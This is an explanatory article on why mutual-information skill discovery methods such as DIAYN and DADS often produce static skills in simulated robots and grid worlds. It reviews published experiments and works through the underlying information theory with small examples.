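# Static skills in mutual-information skill discovery

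## How an agent learns skills without a reward

Unsupervised skill discovery is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent practises without a task to learn behaviours, called skills, for later use. One family of methods rewards the agent for making its skills easy to tell apart, as measured by mutual information, a quantity from information theory. The researchers who designed these methods hoped that skills trained to differ would also take the agent through much of the environment, but the skills are often static, meaning that they change the state little after their first moments. For example, a simulated robot may hold one pose for one skill and a different pose for another.

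*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) gives practical reasons for training without a task reward. When a task's reward is sparse, an agent receives nothing until it reaches the goal by chance. Interacting with an environment also often takes almost no resources, unlike asking people to judge behaviour. An agent that could already run and turn would be much better prepared for a later task.

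In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step it observes a state s (for a simulated robot, mostly joint angles and velocities) and picks an action a, such as a set of joint torques. The environment then moves to a new state. The policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that turns states into actions, usually with some randomness. An episode is one run from a starting state until a time limit or an event that ends the run, such as a fall. Normally a designer also supplies a reward, a number at each step that scores progress on the task, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible.

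Skill discovery removes the task reward and gives the policy one extra input, a label z that stays the same for the whole episode. A skill is the policy's behaviour under one fixed label, so a single network can hold fifty skills. At the start of training, the network's weights are random and it behaves in much the same way under every label. The mutual-information objective trains it to behave differently under different labels.

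### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about the outcome of a random draw. For a label Z that takes each value z with probability p(z), it is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the entropy of a choice between two equally likely values as one bit, and that of a choice among ten as about 3.32 bits. The latter is about 2.30 nats.

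The conditional entropy H(Z|S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, after one has seen the state. Mutual information is the difference that seeing the state makes, and one can write it in two ways:

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The first form measures how much observing the state tells you about the label, and the second measures how much knowing the label narrows down the state. The two are always equal, but they suggest different strategies. The first suggests that an agent should use many labels and make each one recognisable from the states it produces. The second suggests that the agent should visit a wide variety of states overall while keeping each skill predictable. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) calls the first the reverse form and the second the forward form.

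*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) gives a small example that illustrates both forms. An agent has three options (the paper's word for skills). The first always ends in state 1, while the second and third both end in state 2. Suppose the agent picks each option a third of the time, so that H(Z) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. State 1 identifies the option exactly. State 2, which occurs two-thirds of the time, leaves the second and third options equally likely, so H(Z|S) is about 0.67 bits and the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. The forward form gives the same value, since the final state has an entropy of about 0.92 bits and H(S|Z) is zero because the option completely determines the final state.

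The three labels give less than one bit of mutual information because two of them lead to the same behaviour. If the agent instead picks the first label half of the time, the mutual information rises to exactly one bit, the most that two fully distinguishable behaviours can carry. It can divide the other half between the two duplicates in any proportion.

### A bound that a classifier can compute

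Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a robot. The reverse form requires p(z|s), the true probability that label z was active given that the agent is in state s. This probability depends on what the policy does under every label, in every state the agent reaches. The forward form requires a probability distribution over states, which is usually even harder to calculate.

The standard way round the difficulty is to train a classifier. This discriminator, written q(z|s), takes a state and outputs a probability for each label. To see what it buys, write the reverse form as an average over the labels and states that occur when the agent runs:

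I(S;Z) = E[log p(z|s)] − E[log p(z)]

Then add and subtract log q(z|s) inside the first average:

E[log p(z|s)] = E[log q(z|s)] + E[log p(z|s) − log q(z|s)]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the discriminator's, averaged over states. This divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they agree. Dropping it can therefore only lower the total:

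I(S;Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. Barber and Agakov derived it in *The IM Algorithm* (2003) for communication over noisy channels, where a receiver tries to recover a message from a corrupted signal. In skill discovery, the label is the message, the policy and the environment together form the channel, and the discriminator is the receiver. The bound is exact when the discriminator is perfect, while a poor discriminator makes the skills look less distinct than they are. Barber and Agakov proposed alternating between improving the receiver with the channel held fixed and improving the channel with the receiver held fixed.

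The expression inside the average is a single number for each visited state, which is just what a reinforcement learning algorithm needs. It becomes the reward:

r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

### DIAYN's training loop

DIAYN, the method that Eysenbach and colleagues introduced and named after their title, turns the bound into the following loop.

1. At the start of an episode the program draws a label z from N possible labels, each with probability 1/N.
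2. The policy receives the current state with the label attached and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state.
3. The discriminator receives the new state without the label and assigns a probability to each of the N labels. The policy's reward for that step is log q(z|s) + log N.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic adjusts the policy towards actions that raise the total reward over the episode.
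5. The discriminator takes a training step that raises the probability it assigns to the true label in the states the agent visited.

The policy and the discriminator cooperate, since both do better when states make the skill labels easier to infer. Because the policy maximises total reward over an episode, it can learn behaviour that gets low rewards early and higher ones later. This is how skills in one experiment came to leave a shared hallway for an open room.

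For example, with ten equally likely labels, −log p(z) is log 10, or about 2.30 nats. If the discriminator gives the true label a probability of 0.9, then log 0.9 is about −0.11 and the reward for that step is about 2.20 nats. If it gives the true label a probability of 0.1, the same as random guessing, the two terms cancel and the reward is zero.

| Probability given to the true label | Its natural logarithm | Reward in nats |
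|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.30 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

The reward for a state cannot exceed log 10, however distant or hard to reach the state is, because the formula depends only on the discriminator's confidence.

The constant log N matters when episodes can end early, even though the agent's actions don't change it. Without it, the reward would never be positive, and the agent would do best by ending each episode as quickly as possible, for instance by falling over. With it, the reward is positive when the discriminator does better than chance, so the agent benefits from continuing.

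DIAYN keeps the prior p(z) uniform throughout training. VIC, the method of Gregor and colleagues, can learn the prior, so that labels with high rewards are sampled more often. This is the right choice in the three-option example. But Eysenbach and colleagues found that it gives more practice to skills that are already distinct, which improve further, and too little to the rest, which stay as they were. They started from 50 labels and measured the effective number of skills as the exponential of H(Z). Learning the prior cut that number by about a factor of ten on the tasks they tried.

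The other addition concerns randomness in the actions. DIAYN's complete objective is

I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z)

where A is the action. The term I(A;Z|S) on the left penalises skills that one could tell apart by their actions alone. An observer watching a robot arm hold a cup, to take the paper's example, cannot see how hard it squeezes if the cup doesn't move, so a difference in grip force should not count as a difference in skill. After the algebra what remains is H(A|S,Z), a bonus for each skill that acts as randomly as it can. Soft actor-critic already includes a bonus of this kind, and Eysenbach and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.1. In a test with a point moving inside a box, small weights produced skills that travelled a long way in different directions but left large parts of the box unvisited. Larger weights made the skills visit more varied states, up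 to a point where the discriminator could no longer separate them.

Two methods related to DIAYN, VIC and DADS, recur in this literature. Unlike DIAYN, VIC learns its prior, and it rewards only the final state of an episode rather than every state. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) proposed DADS, which uses the forward form and measures how much the label reveals about the next state given the current one. Its reward is high when a transition is easy to predict under the current label and unlikely under the others. Under DADS, the half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, learns to run but tends not to flip, because the landings are hard to predict.

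### What the first experiments found

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted each skill to be distinct and the skills together to explore large parts of the state space. Their first test was a point that starts at the centre of a square and can move directly in any direction. Six skills moved away from one another, as hoped. On two classic control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill, some skills solved the task, and in different ways. Some pole-balancing skills stood still at different places along the track, while others rocked back and forth with different periods.

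The most surprising skills came from the simulated robots, which learned them without a hand-written reward. The half cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant, whose state has 111 dimensions, learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line.

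Some of the learned hopper skills earned at least 1,000 points on the ordinary benchmark reward for hopping forward, the low end of the 1,000 to 3,000 that standard algorithms reach when they train on that reward directly. This slightly overstates how well the skills hopped, because some in that group only stood upright for the whole episode. The ant's scores are weaker evidence. Its benchmark gives a bonus for survival, so an ant that does nothing earns nearly 1,000 points, and no learned skill ran straight ahead and scored higher than that. The half cheetah provides the clearest evidence, because its benchmark separates fast forward running from fast backward running and from flopping about in place, and the learned skills covered the whole range.

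The skills also helped with later tasks. When Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill for each of the three robots and continued training on the real task, all three learned faster than from random weights. They also trained a second policy that only chose which skill to run for the next stretch of time, 10 steps for the cheetah and 100 for the ant. With this policy, the cheetah learned to clear hurdles a quarter of a metre high, and the ant made progress on a course of waypoints around a four-metre square, where it received a reward only on reaching each waypoint. Three standard algorithms without such a hierarchy did worse on both tasks.

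One of the three, VIME, trains a single policy with an exploration bonus, and its comparison with DIAYN is the most relevant to coverage. Eysenbach and colleagues scored both methods on running, jumping and distance from the starting point. On every measure, some DIAYN skills did well and VIME did poorly. Comparing the best of many skills with a single policy favors DIAYN, but the results still show that some of its skills moved away from the starting point.

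### Why researchers expected distinct skills to spread

The forward form of mutual information, I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z), makes it natural to expect skills that spread out, because raising I(S;Z) seems to call for a high H(S), meaning a wide spread of visited states. Sharma and colleagues described the earlier methods as ways to learn diverse skills that cover as much of the state space as possible. Gregor and colleagues had also trained 30 options that spread out in a grid world where, after each step, the agent had a 20 per cent chance of a push in a random direction. Each option learned to head for its own small region. With that much noise, two options that aimed for neighbouring cells would often end up in each other's regions and confuse the classifier, so the objective favoured options that kept apart.

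DIAYN's action-entropy term puts similar noise into the policy. Eysenbach and colleagues argued that a skill that acts randomly must stay far from the other skills to remain recognisable, because its randomness will otherwise carry it into states where the discriminator misclassifies it as one of them. They supported this by analysing an idealised n × n grid with two skill labels. If one skill moves evenly over the top half and the other over the bottom half, the label can be identified from any state and the mutual information reaches its maximum, log 2. With the action-entropy term included, this arrangement is within log 4 / (2n) of the best possible value, a bound that shrinks as the grid grows.

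Eysenbach and colleagues call such an even partition the unique optimum in their main text, but their proof shows only that it attains the maximum. It leaves open whether two skills confined to much smaller patches could attain it too. Near the start of the paper, they warn that a slight difference in states is enough to make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They relied on random actions to push the skills further apart. How far apart the skills end up depends on how much space each one needs before the discriminator can recognise it.

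## What the learned skills look like on simulated robots

The discriminator can recognise a simulated ant's skills even when the ant doesn't travel. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN and DADS on this robot and got static skills, in which the ant holds poses close to its starting point instead of walking.

The experiments used three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the ant, the half cheetah and the humanoid, a two-legged figure with arms. Each experiment ran eight times. In most experiments, the label was a random point on a plane, and the discriminator's reward rose as its guess got closer to that point. Others used a fixed list of labels, 8 for the half cheetah and 16 for the ant. Training on the ant and half cheetah lasted 2 million episodes of at most 200 steps each, or up to 400 million steps in total.

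Park and colleagues were testing their own method, LSD, which rewards distance travelled, but they also tuned its rivals. They searched over two discount factors and seven settings of the action-entropy weight for each method. Neither this search nor raising the label from two dimensions to five got the ant to walk with the rival methods.

### Squares, distances and videos

The usual measure of spread is state coverage. Park and colleagues divided the floor into squares one unit wide, ran 200 episodes with random labels and counted the squares the robot entered. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) uses a newer version, which measures the fraction of squares visited inside a fixed region. For the ant, this region runs from −30 to 30 along both axes, and travel beyond it does not count toward coverage.

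Both counts include only horizontal movement, so a robot that does backflips in place scores no better than one that stands still. The total also doesn't show how much each skill contributes, because a few skills that travel widely can cover many squares while the rest hold poses.

Another measure is the distance between the first and last states of an episode, ‖s_T − s_0‖, which covers posture as well as position. Park and colleagues first rescaled each state dimension, using its mean and spread over 10,000 episodes of random actions, so that no dimension would dominate just because of its units.

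This distance is small for any movement that returns to where it began. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes an extreme case. When a robot's state contains only measurements relative to its own body, a repeated motion can end in exactly the state where it started, which makes the distance zero. The distance also doesn't depend on what happens in the middle of the episode. A robot that immediately drops into a pose and holds it can score the same as one that moves slowly throughout.

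Videos make the difference obvious. Their drawback is that researchers publish only a few clips, and they choose which ones.

### Less movement than a random policy

After training with DIAYN or DADS, the half cheetah and the ant ended closer to their starting points than they did under a random policy. Park and colleagues don't report the same result for the humanoid.

A network with random weights acts more or less at random, so the random policy is roughly where training began. Training therefore reduced the robot's movement. If DIAYN had only been slow to discover walking, its distance should have stayed near the random policy's or risen slowly. Some of the drop may reflect steadier actions, since random torques keep a robot twitching, but a robot that used steadier actions to walk would have covered more distance than the random policy.

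The half cheetah's scores on a hurdle course, where it earned one point for each hurdle cleared, support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues trained eight skills without any task reward, froze them, and then trained a separate controller to choose a skill every 25 steps. They compared skills trained for 500,000 episodes with skills trained for 2 million. For both DIAYN and DADS, longer skill training led to lower scores.

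The decline seems to come from the reward. Slow learning would produce the opposite pattern, and damage from very long training seems unlikely because LSD, with the same network size and the same kind of learning algorithm, improved over the same period. According to Park and colleagues, the discriminator can recover the label more accurately when the robot's states vary little, so the policy shifts from jumping towards holding poses.

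The hurdle evidence comes from two points in training on one task. Park and colleagues mention no such decline on two other tasks that required an ant to turn to a given orientation. The evidence for an active pressure towards stillness is therefore strongest for the half cheetah, where both measurements agree.

### Static skills on the DeepMind Control suite

Later papers often cite Park and colleagues for the claim about static skills. *COLLIE* (2026), for example, cites their work when it warns that maximising mutual information may lead to static behaviours. These citations add no new evidence, but other researchers have seen static skills in their own experiments.

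Laskin (2022), in *Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control*, ran DIAYN on robots from the DeepMind Control suite, another collection of simulated tasks. After 2 million steps, DIAYN had learned what Laskin calls "a small set of static skills". The published evidence is six short clips. Two million steps is a small fraction of what Park and colleagues allowed, so the clips alone can't show whether DIAYN would have learned to move with more training. But Laskin's own method, CIC, produced varied movement in the same number of steps, so there was enough time to learn some.

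In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained 20 skills on the suite's hopper and published frames from eight of them, all from a single run, at intervals of 100 steps. In almost every case the hopper held a static pose after the first 50 to 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode. The poses were mostly distinct, as the objective requires. They appeared even though Voelcker and colleagues used soft actor-critic, which includes the bonus for random actions that Eysenbach and colleagues expected to push skills apart.

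The hopper did hop in the original experiments, which used a version from another collection, OpenAI Gym. In that version, the episode ends when the hopper loses its balance. In the DeepMind version, the episode continues for 1,000 steps even if the hopper falls. Laskin and Voelcker and colleagues both think that this difference in when episodes end explains much of the difference in behaviour. Few behaviours are possible for a hopper that must stay upright, but one that may lie on the floor can hold many recognisable poses there.

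A comparison of task scores supports part of this explanation. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, trained three agents on both hoppers without the task reward and recorded how much of it they would have earned:

- DIAYN
- ICM, which rewards an agent when its predictions turn out wrong
- an agent that received one point for every step

On the Gym hopper, DIAYN scored higher than ICM, but the agent given one point per step scored highest. Much of DIAYN's score could therefore have come from staying upright. On the DeepMind hopper, DIAYN and the one-point agent scored almost nothing. ICM did better, but the best score was only about 3 out of a possible 1,000, so none of the three learned to hop.

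The rule about falling probably isn't the whole explanation. The DeepMind hopper also has an extra joint in its torso, and Voelcker and colleagues didn't run DIAYN on the Gym hopper with early endings switched off, which would have isolated the rule's effect. The Gym half cheetah has no rule about falling, yet Eysenbach and colleagues found skills that ran and flipped.

### Corners in a grid world

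*The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) tested DIAYN in MiniGrid, a family of small mazes. The agent moves from square to square and sees only a 7 × 7 patch of its surroundings. The tasks were to cross an empty room, to fetch a key and unlock a door, to find a goal among four rooms, and to open two doors in the right order. The agent practised ten skills for 25 million frames without a task reward, then trained on the task for another 15 million. Kayal and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

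Kayal and colleagues also mapped where the agent spent its time in mazes with a fixed layout. Under DIAYN, it often stayed in corners or in particular regions where the states were easy to tell apart. An agent with a bonus for rarely visited states spread out most evenly. They suspect that DIAYN's skills were static because there were so few labels compared with the number of states, but they didn't measure how much each skill moved.

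On the key-and-door task, DIAYN never reached the goal in any of its five runs, each with 25 million frames of practice. An ordinary agent with no extra reward first reached it after about 1.2 million frames on average. Until then, that agent had received no reward and was acting more or less at random. As on the ant and the half cheetah, DIAYN got less far than random behaviour.

In a smaller version of this task, with images as observations, the reported averages imply that one of the five DIAYN runs reached the goal by chance after about 18,000 frames and did not reach it again in the rest of its practice.

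When the observations were simple codes for the objects in view, DIAYN had the highest coverage of all the methods in three of the four mazes during training on the task. But this measure counts every square the agent has entered since training began, even if only once by accident, so it can be high even when the finished skills stay in a few places.

DIAYN was also the first to find the goal in the four rooms, after about 2,100 frames on average, compared with about 15,500 for the agent with the bonus for rare states. Luck is a more likely explanation than the one Kayal and colleagues suggest, which is that skills are useful where several rooms look alike. Sixteen copies of the agent each collected 128 frames between policy updates, or 2,048 in total, so on average DIAYN found the goal at about the time of the first update, when it had hardly begun to learn any skills.

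### Poses, small regions and duplicates

Training collapses when it ends in static or closely confined skills even though far-reaching ones were possible. The hopper's skills are static poses. The grid-world agent may keep moving but stay in one corner, which has a similar effect on coverage. The skills can still differ from one another in both cases.

Duplicate skills are a separate problem from static ones, because the robot can still be moving. *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) shows a policy that seems to make the same clockwise turn under every skill label. The objective discourages exact duplicates, since they add nothing to the mutual information.

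Near-duplicate skills are harder to remove. In an example from the same paper, a robot lifts the end of its arm by 9 centimetres for one label and by 10 for another. A person would call these the same skill, but a classifier can separate them perfectly, so the reward is as high as it would be for two unrelated movements.

The measures react differently to each of these outcomes, as the following invented cases show.

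| What the skills do | Squares visited | Start-to-end distance | Can the discriminator tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold different poses on the spot | Few | Depends on how far each pose is from the starting posture | Yes |
| Move around in separate small regions nearby | Few | Small | Yes |
| Run the same long path under every label | One long strip | Large | No, unless small differences reveal the label |
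| Run different large circles back to the start | Many | Near zero | Yes |

Low coverage with an accurate discriminator is a sign of collapse, but it doesn't distinguish poses from small movements. It can also occur without collapse, for instance when a robot has learned several kinds of somersault.

### Half cheetahs that did move

*One After Another* (Shafiullah and Pinto, 2022) provides the clearest later evidence in DIAYN's favour. The paper introduces DISk, which learns one skill at a time and gives each its own network, and compares it with DIAYN and a later version of DADS on four Gym robots: the half cheetah, the hopper, the ant and the swimmer, a chain of links that wriggles through fluid. DIAYN's skills ended up further apart than DISk's on the half cheetah, but DISk's skills covered larger distances on the other three robots.

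Shafiullah and Pinto scored the skills by Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points are. It is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. For each skill, they computed the distance between the set of places where that skill ends and the set of places where all the other skills end, then averaged the results over the skills.

One skill that travels far can dominate the average even when all the others are static. Suppose that nine skills stay at the starting point and a tenth runs 20 metres. For each of the nine, the other set includes the tenth skill's endpoint, so the distance is 20 metres. The tenth skill's distance is also 20 metres, and so is the average. Shafiullah and Pinto also plotted where each half cheetah skill ended over five runs, and from the plots too they judged DIAYN's skills better on that robot.

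In this comparison, Shafiullah and Pinto gave DIAYN's agent and discriminator the robot's velocity as an extra input, to match what DISk used. This helps DIAYN because speed and direction become an easy way to tell skills apart, and the robot has to move to use them. They instead credit DIAYN's success on the half cheetah to the single network that all its skills share, which speeds up learning on simpler robots.

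The DISk paper suggests that the extra input hurt DIAYN on the ant and the swimmer. The discriminator soon identified every skill perfectly, and DIAYN then stopped learning. A controller trained to steer the ant to random points up to 15 units away in each direction never succeeded reliably with DIAYN's skills. With DISk's skills, it generally became reliable after 100,000 to 200,000 steps.

The half cheetah has produced contradictory results. It ran under DIAYN in the experiments of Eysenbach and colleagues and of Shafiullah and Pinto, but moved less than a random policy in those of Park and colleagues. The experiments differ in the discriminator's input, the kind of label and the length of training, so it's unclear which difference matters most. The length of training is a plausible candidate because the half cheetah's skills became less useful for jumping hurdles between 100 million and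 400 million steps. A shorter experiment might have ended while the skills still moved.

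## Why small differences can satisfy the objective

The number of skills sets an upper limit on the mutual information. The entropy of a label with N possible values is largest when all the values are equally likely, and it then equals log N. Since H(Z|S) is never negative,

I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) ≤ log N

For 50 skills, the mutual information can be at most about 5.64 bits, or 3.91 nats. It reaches this limit once each skill can be identified with certainty from any state it visits. After that, making the skills more different cannot raise the score.

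The forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z), has the same limit, even though it seems to reward a wide spread of states. Suppose there are two equally likely skills on a 10 × 10 grid. If each skill spends its time evenly over its own half of the grid, H(S) is log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, and H(S|Z) is log₂ 50, or about 5.64 bits. If each skill instead spends its time evenly over its own patch of four cells, the two entropies are 3 bits and 2 bits. The mutual information is one bit in both cases, because spreading each skill over more cells raises both entropies by the same amount. Two separate and much smaller patches therefore reach the same maximum as the even partition of the grid that Eysenbach and colleagues analysed.

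DIAYN's bonus for random actions breaks this tie. On the grid, an agent can try to move in four directions, and it stays in place if it walks into a wall. Along the border between two skills, each skill has to avoid moves across it, which makes its actions less random. Eysenbach and colleagues conclude that the bonus favours short borders, such as one at a doorway.

However, the bonus does little to reward skills for covering more of the grid. Suppose that two skills each stay in their own corner by moving into the two walls at random, so that each chooses between two moves instead of four. With the weight of 0.1 that DIAYN gives the bonus, these skills score about 0.76 nats in total, while two skills that each roam over half the grid score about 0.82. Covering a hundred cells instead of two therefore adds only about 0.06 nats, compared with the 0.69 that both pairs get for being distinguishable.

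### Shrinking a movement without losing information

Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible transformation of the state:

I(S;Z) = I(f(S);Z)

A transformation f is invertible if one can undo it, as with a change of units from metres to millimetres. Since s can be worked out from f(s), both contain exactly the same amount of information about the label z. The formula also shows this. Mutual information is the average of log(p(s|z)/p(s)), where p(s|z) and p(s) are probability densities. Squeezing one dimension of the state space to a tenth of its length makes both densities ten times as high, so their ratio doesn't change.

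*Estimating Mutual Information* uses this property for a distribution with a sharp peak, where taking the logarithm of both variables makes the mutual information much easier to estimate from samples without changing its true value.

This property is a drawback in skill discovery. In *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) blame it for static skills. Suppose 16 skills each move an ant ten metres in a different direction. Shrinking every position towards the starting point by a factor of 1,000 reduces each trip to one centimetre. The 16 paths are still distinct, so a perfect discriminator can identify every label as well as before.

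Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of states and labels and the distribution they would have if they were independent. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) points out that this divergence can be large even when the underlying samples differ very little, so mutual information can be too. The paper proposes replacing the divergence with a Wasserstein distance, which takes the distance between samples into account.

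### Reading the label from the joints

Many experiments use labels that are points in space, which leaves no N to set a limit. In the LSD paper, Park and colleagues write the discriminator's part of the reward for such labels as

log q(z|s) = −½‖z − μ(s)‖² + constant

Here μ(s) is the label that the discriminator, a neural network, predicts from the state s. VIC's version has the same form, but it predicts the label from the first and last states of the episode.

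The network that computes μ adapts to whatever the policy does. Suppose the label is the point (0.6, −1.2). The ant could bend one joint by 0.06 radians and another by −0.12, or about 3 and 7 degrees, and μ could recover the label by multiplying these angles by ten, without using the ant's position on the floor. If the ant bent its joints half as far, μ could multiply by twenty and the reward would be the same.

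This reward also has a maximum, set by the form of the discriminator. Park and colleagues model the discriminator's errors as normally distributed with a variance of one in every dimension. If the labels come from a standard normal distribution and the discriminator predicts every label perfectly, the variational lower bound equals half a nat per label dimension. For the two-dimensional labels in most of the LSD experiments, that is one nat in total, whether the skills are far-reaching or static.

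Invariance shows only that small movements can score as well as large ones. The objective has infinitely many optima, and Park and colleagues expect training to settle on whichever is easiest to reach, which would explain why it ends with small movements. For an ant, holding a joint at a given angle is easier than learning to walk. This explanation fits their finding that the ant moved less after training than before it, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of mutual information.

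### A corridor with 101 cells

Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 1 to 101, and the agent starts in the middle, at cell 51. The agent has four equally likely skills. The discriminator receives only the cell where an episode ends, as in VIC, and movement is noiseless.

In one solution the skills end in cells 50, 51, 52 and 53, so none goes more than two steps from the start. In another they end in cells 1, 34, 68 and 101. In both solutions, each final cell corresponds to one label, so H(Z|S) is zero and the mutual information is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

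With more skills, the agent has to use more cells to reach the maximum. Fifty skills need at least fifty different final cells, but these can all lie within 25 steps of the start. The agent has to use every cell only when there are 101 skills, which raises the maximum to log₂ 101, or about 6.66 bits.

Research on empowerment, the largest mutual information that an agent's actions can have with its later sensor readings, gives the same count. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation (2014)*, empowerment without noise is the logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the actions can produce. The distance between those states does not affect it.

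Laskin and colleagues give the example of an agent with four skills in a 10 × 10 grid. The skills can maximize the objective by each moving to a different neighbouring cell, leaving 96 of the 100 cells unused. They expect that an agent trained with the forward form instead would visit varied cells at first, because of the H(S) term, but that its skills could still settle on neighbouring cells once the discriminator became accurate.

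They conclude that an agent needs a large set of possible labels, so that maximising the mutual information also forces it to visit a wide range of states. They also see a risk in having too many, because with 100 skills in the same grid, the agent could assign one cell to each label and merely memorise the map.

Both solutions in the corridor example earn 2 bits, so the objective doesn't favour nearby cells over distant ones. But an untrained agent visits nearby cells more often. If it takes 100 random steps left or right, it usually ends within about ten cells of where it began, so nearby cells are the first that can be divided among the skills.

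### When every state counts

DIAYN scores every state in an episode, so the route matters as well as the destination. Suppose two equally likely skills move across an open floor divided into cells, and ten states are recorded for each skill, including the starting cell. Suppose also that the skills spend equal time in any cell they both visit. In a shared cell, both labels are equally likely, so the discriminator is left with one bit of uncertainty, while in a cell that only one skill visits, no uncertainty remains. The mutual information in bits is therefore the fraction of recorded states in cells that only one skill visits.

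Suppose one skill takes a single step left, the other takes a single step right, and both then stand still. They share only the starting cell, which accounts for one recorded state in ten, so the mutual information is 0.9 bits. If they keep running in opposite directions, they end 18 cells apart, but the mutual information is still 0.9 bits.

Now suppose both skills walk four steps forward before one turns left and the other turns right. They share five of their ten states, so the mutual information drops to 0.5 bits.

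| What the two skills do | Steps each skill takes | Final distance between them | Shared states out of ten | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step apart and stop | 1 | 2 cells | 1 | 0.9 bits |
| Run apart from the start | 9 | 18 cells | 1 | 0.9 bits |
| Walk together, then run apart | 9 | 10 cells | 5 | 0.5 bits |

Running apart takes each skill through nine cells of its own, while stepping apart takes it through one, so running apart is not just an enlarged version of stepping apart. The scores are equal because all nine cells identify the same label, and the ninth gives the discriminator no more information than the first. Invertible rescaling therefore doesn't cover every case in which greater distance leaves the objective unchanged.

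The comparison also shows that the objective mainly penalizes skills that travel. If the only way to a distant area is through a shared passage, every step in the passage lowers the average. Five shared states lower it by half a bit in an episode with ten recorded states, but by only 0.005 bits in one with 1,000. On the ant, where episodes last at most 200 steps, two skills that walk together for 100 steps before separating lose half of the available information, while two that take up different poses straight away lose almost none.

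### How much noise pushes skills apart

The argument from invariance depends on any noise shrinking along with the movement. Dividing a robot's recorded positions by 1,000 shrinks the recording errors too and loses no information. But if the robot itself moves a thousandth as far and its sensors are no more accurate, their errors can hide the movement completely. Moving less is therefore not an invertible rescaling when the noise is fixed.

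The size of this effect is known exactly for a simple case. Suppose that two equally likely skills end at two points on a line, and that the discriminator sees each position with normally distributed noise added. Let x be half the distance between the points, in standard deviations of the noise. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, give a formula that amounts to

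I = x² − E[log cosh(x² − xY)]

in nats, where Y is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Converted to bits, it gives these values:

| Distance between the skills, in standard deviations | Mutual information in bits | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Without limit | 1 | 0.01 |

The objective therefore does reward two nearby skills for moving apart, contrary to what the argument from invariance suggests, but the extra reward soon becomes negligible. If the noise has a standard deviation of one centimetre, skills six centimetres apart already give 99 per cent of the available information. Moving them to opposite sides of the room would add about a hundredth of a bit.

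*Empowerment (2013)*, a review of that field, describes the same contrast for sequences of actions. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring places count as much as two that end far apart. With a little noise, the pair that ends further apart counts for more, because their outcomes overlap less. The review describes noise as a kind of distance measure, since it determines how hard two outcomes are to tell apart.

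The review also warns that a simulated robot has no natural noise level. If a simulator tracked and reported positions with unlimited precision, a single coordinate could carry unlimited information about a continuous label. In practice, random actions blur each skill's states, and a discriminator with limited training cannot pick out arbitrarily small differences. Both effects should push skills apart, up to a point. This fits the grid world of Gregor and colleagues, where random pushes were large relative to the cells and the skills spread out.

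A robot with many joints can make its skills distinguishable without leaving its starting point. The ant's state includes eight leg-joint angles. If each joint can take two clearly different angles, there are up to 2⁸, or 256, poses, although the ant may not be able to hold all of them. That is far more than the 16 labels in Park and colleagues' experiments with a fixed list of skills. Noise of a few degrees would make very similar poses indistinguishable, but would still leave plenty of distinct poses for 16 labels.

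### When spreading out keeps paying

With unlimited labels, the incentive to spread out can continue indefinitely. *C-STEP (2026)* derives the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes when the outcomes carry a small, fixed amount of normally distributed noise. It equals the differential entropy of the outcomes (a version of entropy for continuous quantities) minus a constant that depends only on the noise.

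If the outcomes fill a line evenly, doubling the line's length adds one bit of information, whatever its original length. This is the continuous counterpart of the corridor, where twice as many cells would allow twice as many distinguishable skills. A fixed list of N labels removes the incentive to keep extending the line, because the information cannot exceed log N.

Continuous labels avoid the fixed list, but the usual reward for them still levels off. Suppose that a policy turns a two-dimensional label into a position on the floor by multiplying it by k, and that the position has noise with standard deviation σ in each direction. The true mutual information is log(1 + k²/σ²) nats, which keeps growing as the skills spread out. But when the discriminator assumes a variance of one, as in the LSD paper's comparison with DIAYN, the best value that the lower bound can reach is

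k² / (k² + σ²)

which never exceeds one nat.

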